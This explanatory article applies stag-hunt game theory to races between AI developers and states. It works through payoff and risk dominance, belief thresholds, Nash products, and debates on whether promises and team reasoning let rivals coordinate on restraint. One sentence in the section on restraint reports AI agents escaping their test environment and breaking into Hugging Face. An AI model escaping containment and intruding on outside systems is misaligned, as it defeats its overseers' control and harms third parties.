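# Risk dominance and payoff dominance in stag-hunt models of AI races

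## What is a stag hunt, and why is it used to describe an AI race?

A stag hunt is a game in which everyone does best by joining a common effort, but anyone who joins alone does worst. Each player can instead choose a safer option that yields less than a successful joint effort but doesn't depend on anyone else. In game theory, a game is any situation in which what one party gets depends on what the others choose. Some authors call the stag hunt the assurance game or the trust dilemma. Writers on AI policy use it to think about rival companies or states that can each hold back from building more powerful AI systems or push ahead at full speed.

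Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the original story in a few lines of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), while describing early humans who had begun to cooperate but hardly thought about the next day. A group of them sets out to catch a deer, and each man knows that the hunt depends on his staying at his post. Then a hare runs past one of them, and he chases it without caring that this makes his companions lose the deer.

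*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) lists what Rousseau's story leaves open: how much a hare is worth against a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, and whether two hunters might both run after the hare. The modern game answers these questions by assuming that a hunter can catch a hare whatever the others do, that nobody can catch a deer alone, and that a share of a deer is worth a good deal more than a hare. Skyrms also found the same structure in two examples from David Hume. In one, two men row a boat, and a man who pulls alone wastes his effort. In the other, two neighbours can drain a shared meadow only if both do their part. Hume thought two neighbours would manage this but a thousand never would, which is relevant to an AI race because there are more than two AI companies.

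### The payoffs

In the AI version, each player chooses either restraint, which means holding back frontier development, or racing, which means continuing it at full speed. A player's payoff is R when both restrain, T when it races alone, P when both race, and S when it restrains alone. (The letters come from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward, temptation, punishment and sucker.) A game is a stag hunt when R exceeds T, T is at least P, and P exceeds S.

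Any numbers in that order will work. The table below uses R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 0, which are chosen to make the reasoning easy to follow and are not estimates. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the strict version of Rousseau's hunt, a hare is worth the same whether or not the other hunter is also chasing hares, so T and P are equal. Here T is larger, because a player who races gains from having no competitor. Skyrms counts this variant as a stag hunt too, since it has the same tension.

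A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each choice is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. One can find the equilibria in a table this small by checking each cell.

If both players restrain, each gets 10. If A switches to racing while B still restrains, A's payoff falls to 8, and likewise for B. Neither player gains by switching alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

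Suppose that A restrains and B races. A gets 0 but could get 5 by racing too. B gets 8 but could get 10 by restraining. Each player could do better by switching alone, so this cell is not an equilibrium. The same is true when A races and B restrains.

If both players race, each gets 5. A player that switches to restraint on its own gets 0. Mutual racing is therefore also an equilibrium, although both players would get more from mutual restraint.

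In the mismatched cells, the lone racer gets 8 and its rival gets 0, but the racer would have done better by matching the rival's restraint. Players in a stag hunt therefore have no incentive to exploit each other. If they race, they do so because they expect the other side to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method identifies which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives, but doesn't predict which strategy the other player will choose. This limitation matters a great deal here because the game has two stable outcomes.

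### How the prisoner's dilemma differs

Many accounts of the AI race assume a prisoner's dilemma, which is familiar to most people who know any game theory. Raising T from 8 to 12 in the table, with everything else unchanged, produces that game.

If the rival restrains, racing now yields 12 and restraint yields 10. If the rival races, racing yields 5 and restraint yields 0, as before. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because either player would gain 2 by switching to racing. Only mutual racing is stable, so the players end up with 5 each, although mutual restraint would give them 10 each.

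The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player will race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so reassurance doesn't help and somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing a penalty of more than 2 on a lone racer. In the stag hunt, a player with the same certainty will hold back without any change to the payoffs. Skyrms describes the prisoner's dilemma as a conflict between individual rationality and mutual benefit, and the stag hunt as a conflict, for a rational player, between mutual benefit and personal risk.

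Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1 and supposes that after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. He allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and defect from then on. The game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each. A permanent defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for a total of 7 on average. Two permanent defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a defector expects 4. These payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt. So rivals who expect to deal with each other again may be in a stag hunt even if each single encounter is a prisoner's dilemma, though they still have to trust each other enough to begin cooperating.

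### Jervis and the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to arms and war in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He ranked the outcomes for a state in the same order as the hunters would rank theirs. The best outcome is for all states to cooperate and disarm. The second best is to keep a high level of arms while others disarm, the third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and the worst is to be disarmed while others are armed. These outcomes correspond to R, T, P and S, in descending order.

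Jervis argues that states may arm even if they all put disarmament first, because a state will not cooperate unless it thinks the others will. The other side may not understand the situation, may give in to impulse like a hunter who chases a passing rabbit, or may suspect that a third party is unreliable. Voicing such a doubt makes things worse, because the others then have more reason to expect the doubter to defect, and so more reason to defect themselves.

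Jervis also found a case in which a planner overlooked mutual restraint. In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson considered a railway from Quetta to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, both would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. Nicholson concluded in favour of building, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Nicholson had compared T, S and P but left out R. R is greater than T in a stag hunt and less than T in a prisoner's dilemma, so his analysis can't show which game Britain faced.

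The security dilemma in Jervis's title is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars. Between the world wars, however, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid a foreign coast, so Japan had reason to worry whatever the British intended. Jervis lists this among three difficulties that international politics adds to the stag hunt. The others are that a state content with the status quo may later change its mind or its leaders, and that states seek territory and supplies beyond their borders to protect what they have. All three give a state grounds to doubt that its rival's restraint will last, or to see the rival's precautions as preparations for attack. Of the payoffs, Jervis thought a low S, meaning a heavy loss for a state that is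 exploited, did most to drive the security dilemma.

### Restraint and racing in AI

When the players are AI developers, restraint usually means slowing down rather than stopping. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow how quickly their models gain capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that this "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that it should give companies time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators time to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, in one country or internationally.

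Writers who model governments tend to distinguish racing from pausing more sharply. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can either pause, which means temporarily halting development to make it as safe as possible, or race, which means continuing with standard precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing if it makes decisions about AI mainly to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.

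A company could count as restrained under one of these definitions and as racing under another. In 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after some of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November of that year, Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). A table with two rows cannot represent half measures like these, so it is a useful simplification only if the choice that matters is between mostly holding back and mostly pressing on.

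The argument for calling the AI race a stag hunt is that, unlike catching Rousseau's hare, winning the race could destroy the winner. A state or company that races alone might gain a commanding lead, but it might also lose control of a system it built in haste, which would make the lead worthless. If that danger is large enough, T falls below R. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds a model on this point. Roussel and colleagues' model has a region they call "Trust", where both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but fear pausing alone. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China for different reasons. Their stag is the gains from commerce and the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat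 from the other.

Others think that T is larger than R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, but reject, the view that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence can dominate everybody else. They model that view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 for T, R, P and S. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth.

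What the players say in public does little to show whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* took this as a sign of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. But that description fits both games, since in both of them stopping together (R) is better than racing together (P), which is better than stopping alone (S). It would be more useful to ask Hassabis what DeepMind would do if all its rivals had already stopped and nothing prevented it from carrying on, because it would carry on in a prisoner's dilemma but stop in a stag hunt.

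In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, Axios reported. Both claims compare P with S. Like Nicholson's memorandum, they leave out what America would want if China did hold back.

Suppose the optimists about R are right and the payoffs are 10, 8, 5 and 0. Mutual restraint then pays each side twice what mutual racing pays. It also needs no policing once both sides expect it, because a side that broke away would cut its own payoff from 10 to 8. But a government that races is sure of at least 5, while one that restrains may get nothing. The payoffs determine how confident a government must be that its rival will restrain before restraint is worth the risk. Even if it prefers mutual restraint and believes its rival does too, it may still race, because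 the rival faces the same payoffs and may be just as nervous.

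## What makes one equilibrium safer than another?

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint gives each player a higher payoff, but racing can be less risky. Game theorists call the first advantage payoff dominance and the second risk dominance. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, uses both in a set of rules for selecting a single equilibrium in any game.

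An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In every stag hunt, mutual restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because R exceeds T and T is at least P. The comparison involves only R and P, since nobody receives T or S at either equilibrium.

Risk dominance depends on how much a player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium, a comparison that uses all four payoffs. With the payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, a player who leaves mutual restraint loses R − T, or 2, and a player who leaves mutual racing loses P − S, or 5. In a symmetric game, where both players face the same payoffs, the equilibrium with the larger loss is risk dominant, which here is mutual racing.

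An equilibrium's safety can be measured by how much a player loses by leaving it, because a player that doesn't know what its rival will do can end up outside an equilibrium by mistake. If it races and the rival restrains, it gets 2 less than if it had also restrained. If it restrains and the rival races, it gets 5 less than if it had also raced. Racing is safer in the sense that a wrong guess does less damage.

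### How sure must a player be?

Suppose a player thinks that its rival will restrain with probability q and race with probability 1 − q. Its expected payoff from each choice is the average of the two possible payoffs, weighted by these probabilities:

Restraint: qR + (1 − q)S

Racing: qT + (1 − q)P

Restraint is a best reply when its expected payoff is at least as high:

qR + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P

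Collecting the terms in q on one side and those in 1 − q on the other gives:

q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S)

The left side is the gain from matching a rival's restraint, multiplied by the chance of getting it. The right side is the cost of lone restraint, multiplied by the chance of paying it. Solving for q gives the belief threshold, q*, which is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is a best reply:

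q* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

In the example, q* is 5 / (5 + 2), or 5/7, so a player should restrain only if it is at least about 71 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 60 per cent, racing has the higher expected payoff, 6.8 against 6 for restraint. At 80 per cent, restraint has the higher expected payoff, 8 against 7.4 for racing.

A player with no idea what its rival will do might give each choice a probability of one half. Restraint is then better if q* is below one half. Because q* is P − S divided by the sum of the two losses, R − T and P − S, it is below one half exactly when R − T is larger than P − S. Adding T + S to both sides gives R + S > T + P, which compares the totals of the two rows of a player's payoffs. All these tests therefore agree in a symmetric game. In the example, q* = 5/7 is above one half, R − T = 2 is less than P − S = 5, and R + S = 10 is less than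 T + P = 13, so mutual racing is risk dominant.

Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, objects to using one half as the dividing line, because a player may know its rival's preferences and temperament well enough to expect one choice more than the other. This is a fair objection to using risk dominance to predict what two particular governments will do.

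Harsanyi and Selten's own justification starts from each player's uncertainty about what the other believes. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic equilibrium*, each player assumes that its rival already knows which equilibrium will occur, and assigns a probability z to mutual restraint. The player restrains if its z is above q*. Its rival can't observe z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the rival expects it to restrain with probability 1 − q*. In the example that is 2/7, or about 29 per cent, which is below the 71 per cent that each player needs in order to restrain, so both race. Both restrain only if 1 − q* exceeds q*, which again means that q* must be below one half.

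The even spread of z is still an assumption. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) call rules of this kind somewhat ad hoc because their proponents assume the players' uncertainty without deriving it from the players' information.

### What a rival's choice is worth

The belief threshold q* depends only on the differences R − T and P − S. Adding a constant to both of a player's payoffs against a given choice by its rival (R and T, or P and S) therefore doesn't change the player's best replies or risk dominance. It can reverse payoff dominance, though.

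| Change to the example | R | T | P | S | q* | Payoff dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5/7 | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing |
| Subtract 8 from R and T | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5/7 | Mutual racing | Mutual racing |
| Add 10 to R and T | 20 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 5/7 | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing |

Subtracting the same amount from R and T can make mutual racing pay more than mutual restraint, so that the game is no longer a stag hunt, but a player with any given belief about its rival would still make the same choice. Lahiri demonstrates this with a stag hunt whose payoffs are 5, 4, 2 and 0. Subtracting 4 from R and T leaves the threshold at 2/3 but makes the risk-dominant equilibrium payoff dominant as well.

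The constant stands for the part of a player's payoff that depends only on its rival's choice. For example, if a rival's restraint makes a catastrophic accident in the rival's laboratory less likely, the player benefits whether it shows restraint or races. This benefit gives the player a strong reason to want its rival to show restraint, but no reason to show restraint itself.

Van Damme notes that Harsanyi and Selten's full theory isn't invariant in this way, because it also compares the payoffs at different equilibria. When the two kinds of dominance conflicted, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, a ranking that Harsanyi later reversed. Their original theory therefore selects mutual restraint in the first row of the table and mutual racing in the second, although the best reply to every belief is the same in both. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to prefer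 risk dominance, but it won't trouble those who think players will naturally expect each other to aim for the outcome that is best for both. People seem to be sensitive to both kinds of dominance, since *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) found in an experiment that each had an independent effect on their choices.

### When the rivals are unequal

Two AI developers, or two states, are unlikely to face the same payoffs. One may lose far more than the other by holding back alone. Let R1, T1, P1 and S1 be player 1's payoffs, and R2, T2, P2 and S2 player 2's.

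For each equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses from deviating alone. Game theorists call the result a Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant, so restraint wins when:

(R1 − T1)(R2 − T2) > (P1 − S1)(P2 − S2)

When the players are equal, each product is the square of one player's loss. In the running example, the products are 4 for restraint and 25 for racing, which gives the same answer as before.

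Multiplying the players' losses has an advantage over adding them because payoffs in game theory have no common unit, and nobody can say whether one unit of American payoff equals one unit of Chinese payoff. If an analyst multiplied all of player 2's payoffs by ten, both products would grow tenfold and the comparison between them would not change. A sum would give player 2's losses more weight only because the scale changed.

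The condition on the products is equivalent to a simpler one, that q1* + q2* is less than 1. To prove this, write a1 and a2 for the players' losses from leaving mutual restraint (R − T), and b1 and b2 for their losses from leaving mutual racing (P − S). All four are positive in a stag hunt. Player 1's threshold is b1 / (a1 + b1), and player 2's is b2 / (a2 + b2). The thresholds add up to less than 1 when q1* is less than 1 − q2*, that is, when:

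b1 / (a1 + b1) < a2 / (a2 + b2)

Multiplying both sides by the two positive denominators gives:

b1a2 + b1b2 < a1a2 + b1a2

Removing b1a2 from both sides leaves b1b2 < a1a2, the condition on the Nash products. Each step is reversible, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Suppose that player 1 has a threshold of 0.3 and player 2 a threshold of 0.8. Scale doesn't matter, so each player's two losses can be set to add up to 10. Player 1 then loses 7 by leaving mutual restraint and 3 by leaving mutual racing, while player 2 loses 2 and 8, respectively. If player 1's threshold falls to 0.1, its losses become 9 and 1.

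| q1* | q2* | Sum | Product for restraint | Product for racing | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 3 × 8 = 24 | Mutual racing |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 1 × 8 = 8 | Mutual restraint |

Harsanyi and Selten's account of beliefs shows why the answer changes. When player 1's threshold is 0.3 and player 2's is 0.8, player 1 expects player 2 to restrain with probability 0.2, and player 2 expects player 1 to restrain with probability 0.7. Each expectation is below that player's threshold, so both race. If player 1's threshold drops to 0.1, its expectation of 0.2 is enough for it to restrain. The lower threshold also raises player 2's expectation of restraint to 0.9, so player 2 restrains too, although its own payoffs have not changed.

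Testing each player separately would miss this. Lahiri calls a choice risk dominant for a player if it is the best reply to more than half of the possible beliefs about the other player, and attributes this definition to Harsanyi and Selten. By that test, in both rows of the table, player 1 should restrain and player 2 should race, which is not an equilibrium. Lahiri recognises the problem and handles it by letting players start from uneven beliefs. But van Damme says that Harsanyi and Selten originally defined risk dominance using the Nash product, which avoids the problem because it compares whole equilibria.

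Van Damme also gives a geometric version, using a square whose two sides measure the probability that player 1 restrains and the probability that player 2 does. Restraint is the best reply for both players in a rectangle of area (1 − q1*)(1 − q2*), and racing is the best reply for both in a rectangle of area q1*q2*. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger rectangle. In the running example, racing covers about half of the square (25/49) and restraint about a twelfth (4/49). In the rest, one player's best reply is to restrain and the other's is to race. A similar comparison helps explain which equilibrium a large population tends to reach.

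### The axioms behind the rule

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule for games of this size from four axioms, so it doesn't depend only on their account of how players form beliefs. In van Damme's version, the axioms apply to any game with two players, two choices each, and two equilibria in which a player who switches alone does worse.

The completeness axiom requires that either one equilibrium risk dominates the other or they tie. Under the symmetry axiom, they tie if the players' positions mirror each other and each player prefers a different equilibrium, as when two companies must settle on a common technical standard and each prefers its own by the same margin. Best-reply invariance means that two games with the same best replies must have the same result. Under payoff monotonicity, if restraint risk dominates or ties, it must risk dominate after one player's payoff from mutual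 restraint rises and nothing else changes.

These axioms determine the rule. The players' thresholds determine all their best replies, so by invariance the choice between equilibria can depend only on q1* and q2*. Suppose the thresholds add up to 1, for instance 0.3 and 0.7. In a mirrored game with these thresholds, player 1 gets 7 from the first equilibrium and 3 from the second, player 2 gets 3 and 7, and both get nothing if their choices don't match. By symmetry, that game is a tie, so every game with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 is a tie.

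When the thresholds sum to 1, raising R1 lowers player 1's threshold and brings the sum below 1, so monotonicity makes restraint dominant. If the sum is above 1, racing must dominate. If restraint dominated or tied instead, raising R1 until the sum reached 1 would make restraint dominant, but a game with that sum has already been shown to be a tie.

Any other rule for these games must violate at least one of the axioms. Invariance is the natural one to dispute, because it means the choice between equilibria can't depend on how much better off both players would be at one than at the other.

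### Risk aversion and maximin

The "risk" in risk dominance is strategic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what somebody else will do. The derivation of q* assumes only that a player maximises its expected payoff, not that it dislikes risk. Van Damme and Carlsson give the example of a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. Even someone with no aversion to risk should refuse unless they are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept.

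Risk aversion can still affect the result by changing the payoffs. Suppose that 10, 8, 5 and 0 are amounts of money, and that a player values money at its square root, so each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The payoffs become about 3.16, 2.83, 2.24 and 0, and the threshold rises from 71 to about 87 per cent. Payoffs in game theory normally include the player's attitude to risk, so an analyst who also adjusted the threshold for risk aversion would count it twice.

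Risk dominance also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In a stag hunt, the worst result of racing is P and the worst result of restraint is S. P is always larger, so a maximin player always races, however small the difference and however likely its rival is to restrain. If S were 4 instead of 0 in the running example, a player who restrained alone would lose only 1 compared with racing, and q* would fall to 1/3, making restraint risk dominant. A maximin player would still race, because racing guarantees at least 5 and restraint guarantees only 4.

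Maximin and risk dominance can also give different results in Van Damme and Carlsson's basic game. The safe choice always yields x, a number between 0 and 1, while the risky one yields 1 if both players take it and 0 otherwise. Maximin selects the safe choice at every value of x, but the safe equilibrium is risk dominant only when x is above one half.

### Degrees of safety, and more than two players

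Restraint is risk dominant in a symmetric game whether its threshold is 0.49 or 0.05, but with the lower threshold it remains the best reply under far more doubt about the other player. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) introduced p-dominance, which captures this difference and also applies to games with more than two choices. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best reply whenever that player assigns a probability of at least p to the others playing their parts. In the running example, mutual restraint is p-dominant for any p of 5/7 or more, and mutual racing for any p of 2/7 or more. An equilibrium with a lower minimum p requires less confidence in the other players. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below one half.

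Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, give each player its own p. They prove that the equilibrium is robust if the players' values add up to less than 1. Robust means that when there is a small chance that the payoffs differ from those in the table, the players still have an equilibrium in which they behave almost as before. With two players and two choices, the values add up to less than 1 exactly when the equilibrium is risk dominant.

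With more than two players, the measures of safety no longer agree. Van Damme considers n hunters who each choose between a hare, which is always worth x, and a stag, which is worth 1 to each hunter if all of them hunt it and nothing otherwise. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, the stag equilibrium is risk dominant when (1 − x)^(n − 1) > x. Carlsson and van Damme instead assume that the hunters observe the payoffs with slight errors, and find that they should hunt the stag only when x < 1/n. Kajii and Morris's condition gives the same limit, because each hunter must believe with probability at least x that all the others will hunt the stag, and the n thresholds of x must sum to less than 1.

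With three hunters and a hare worth 0.35 of a share of the stag, the stag is the safer choice by Harsanyi and Selten's definition, because 0.65 squared is about 0.42, which is more than 0.35. It isn't the safer choice by Carlsson and van Damme's definition, because 0.35 is more than one third. Under both definitions, the stag is harder to justify in a larger group. For two hunters, the stag is the safer choice if a hare is worth less than half a share. For ten, the hare must be worth less than about 0.18 of a share by Harsanyi and Selten's definition, and less than 0.1 by Carlsson and van Damme's.

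## Should rational players choose the better outcome or the safer one?

With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, mutual restraint is payoff dominant and mutual racing is risk dominant, so the two criteria recommend opposite choices. Game theorists have found it surprisingly hard to show why rational players would reach the outcome they both prefer, even when both know the payoffs and each knows that the other is rational and knows them too.

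Which choice is best depends on what the other player does. A should restrain only if it has good enough reason to expect B to restrain, and B is in the same position. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle and show that it arises even in a much easier game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but the standard assumptions about rationality imply only that each player should choose whatever the other will choose. High is the safer choice as well as the better one, so the problem exists even without the risk that the stag hunt adds.

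### The case for payoff dominance

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance in 1988. Their reasoning was roughly this:

1. A theory of rationality should recommend a single equilibrium in every game, and rational players know what it recommends.
2. Risk matters only when players are unsure what the others will do.
3. If one equilibrium is better for everybody than any other, nobody has a reason to want a different one.
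4. Rational players will therefore expect each other to choose it, so they are no longer unsure and the risk disappears.

A player who accepts all four steps is certain that its rival will show restraint, so it does too. On this view, two rivals need no treaty or inspections if each knows that restraint is better for both and that the other is rational. If they race anyway, at least one has misjudged the payoffs or the other player.

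The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because both players can want an outcome that neither expects. Harsanyi and Selten justified the move with an extra axiom, that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. Gold and Colman object that the axiom gives no insight into the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and report that Harsanyi and Selten themselves considered it a temporary workaround.

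One argument for choosing the better equilibrium draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The argument is that the players would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, and since both know this, they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this almost amounts to assuming collective rationality, when the task was to derive it from the reasoning of individuals. Gold and Colman make a similar point about a more recent theory called virtual bargaining, borrowing the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark about social contracts that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all.

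Payoff dominance also does not depend on how bad it is to restrain alone. If S were −1,000 instead of 0, mutual restraint would still be payoff dominant, but a player would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure that its rival would restrain too before restraint was worth the risk. The $10,000 bet that van Damme and Carlsson describe has the same structure, and they think many people would hesitate to accept it even after talking to the other person.

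The simplest argument for risk dominance assumes that the rival is equally likely to restrain or race. Gold and Colman call this kind of argument fallacious because the rival reasons about its choice rather than choosing at random. If even odds make it rational to race, the rival can work that out too and will certainly race, which contradicts the even odds. Harsanyi and Selten avoid the contradiction by treating the players' starting beliefs as provisional. Players revise their beliefs and plans until the two are consistent, and the starting beliefs determine which equilibrium they reach. But someone still has to choose those starting beliefs, and a player that began nearly certain of its rival's restraint would reach mutual restraint by the same procedure.

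### Harsanyi changes his mind

In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) proposed a different rule, which selects the most likely equilibrium. It estimates how likely each equilibrium is from how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. Harsanyi no longer favoured an equilibrium for being better for everyone. In the running example, a player has a stronger incentive to match a rival that races than one that does not, so the new rule favours mutual racing.

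According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi dropped the payoff-dominance principle because an argument by the economist Robert Aumann had convinced him that an agreement to cooperate may be worthless. Harsanyi and Selten had already discussed this argument in 1988. They concluded that talking might not be enough to bring players to the better equilibrium, so anyone who thinks rational players should reach it has to build payoff dominance into the definition of rationality. In 1995, Harsanyi took the same argument as a reason to leave payoff dominance out. Both responses are consistent with Aumann's argument, which is about what players can learn from each other's promises and doesn't settle what "rational" should mean.

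### What is a promise worth?

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann questioned whether players will keep an agreement to play a Nash equilibrium just because nobody gains by being the only one to break it. He accepted that a player should keep its side of the agreement if it expects the other side to do the same, but he denied that making the agreement gives it any reason to expect that.

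Suppose A promises B that it will restrain. If A means it, A gets 10 when B restrains and 0 when B races, so A wants B to restrain. If A secretly plans to race, it gets 8 when B restrains and 5 when B races, so it still wants B to restrain. A therefore has a reason to make the promise whatever it plans to do. B can see this from the payoffs and should learn nothing from the promise. If B thought beforehand that A was 60 per cent likely to restrain, it should still think so afterwards, and that is less than the 71 per cent B needs. The same reasoning applies whenever T is larger than P.

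In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguish two properties of promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Hi-Lo, "I will choose High" has both properties, because a player planning to choose Low would want the other player to choose Low too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither. In the running example, if B believes A's promise, A gets 10 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing, but it isn't self-signalling.

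Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. One reason to agree with them is that A gains nothing by deceiving B. If B believes A's promise and restrains, A does better to restrain too. A has a reason to race only if it thinks B probably won't believe the promise, and it would then make the promise anyway because it gets 8 instead of 5 if B restrains after all. Farrell has also argued that timing matters. If A has already chosen to race when it speaks, it has every reason to lie, but if it speaks before choosing, it can still restrain when it sees that B has taken the promise seriously. Aumann's argument survives this point, because A may doubt that B was persuaded, and B may guess that A has doubts. But the players' distrust then comes from their expectations about each other, not from any advantage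 in cheating.

Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Even a little honesty can make a difference. Suppose B starts out 60 per cent confident that A will restrain, and that everyone who intends to restrain promises to, but only half of those who intend to race make the same promise. Out of 100 players in A's position, 60 would promise sincerely and 20 falsely. After hearing the promise, B should raise its estimate to 60/80, or 75 per cent, which is enough for it to restrain. This works only if B has grounds to think that A minds lying.

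Farrell and Rabin describe a business case in which talk seems to work without being self-signalling. Two firms have been competing hard, and one proposes that both cut output to raise prices. The proposing firm wants its competitor to cut output whether or not it plans to do so itself, so by Aumann's reasoning the proposal should have no effect. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense mostly support the law.

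Aumann's argument no longer holds when T equals P, as in the strict version of Rousseau's hunt. Take R = 7, T = 5, P = 5 and S = 0. The belief threshold is still 5/7, but a player who plans to race now gets 5 whatever its rival does. It gains nothing from a false promise, so even a slight dislike of lying would stop it from making one, and a rival that hears a promise has good reason to believe it. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found experimental support for this distinction, as agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference over the other side's choice. A developer that races would usually rather have no competitor, so T is probably larger than P in an AI race. If Aumann is right, rivals in such a race should give little weight to statements of goodwill and look for actions that a player planning to race would be unwilling to take.

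His argument is about a single encounter, though. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) studies games that are repeated many times and in which one outcome is better for both players than every other, as mutual restraint is in a stag hunt. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed rule based on a limited memory of past moves, instead of maximising its payoff. Aumann and Sorin prove that the repeated game has equilibria in which neither player randomises, and that all of these give both players close to the best possible payoff. So this kind of doubt about the other player can help both of them if they play enough rounds.

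### Asking "what should we do?"

The arguments so far assume that each player asks what it should do, given what it expects the other to do. Some philosophers and economists think this is the wrong question. The idea that a team of individuals can itself count as an agent dates to the 1960s, according to Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency*. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the best-known versions.

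A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "what should we do?" It looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group and, if there is a single best combination, does its own part in it. In the running example, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 if both restrain, 8 if only one does and 10 if both race. Mutual restraint is best for the pair, so a team reasoner restrains. It avoids the circle of expectations because it chooses among combinations rather than looking for the best reply to a guess about the other player's choice.

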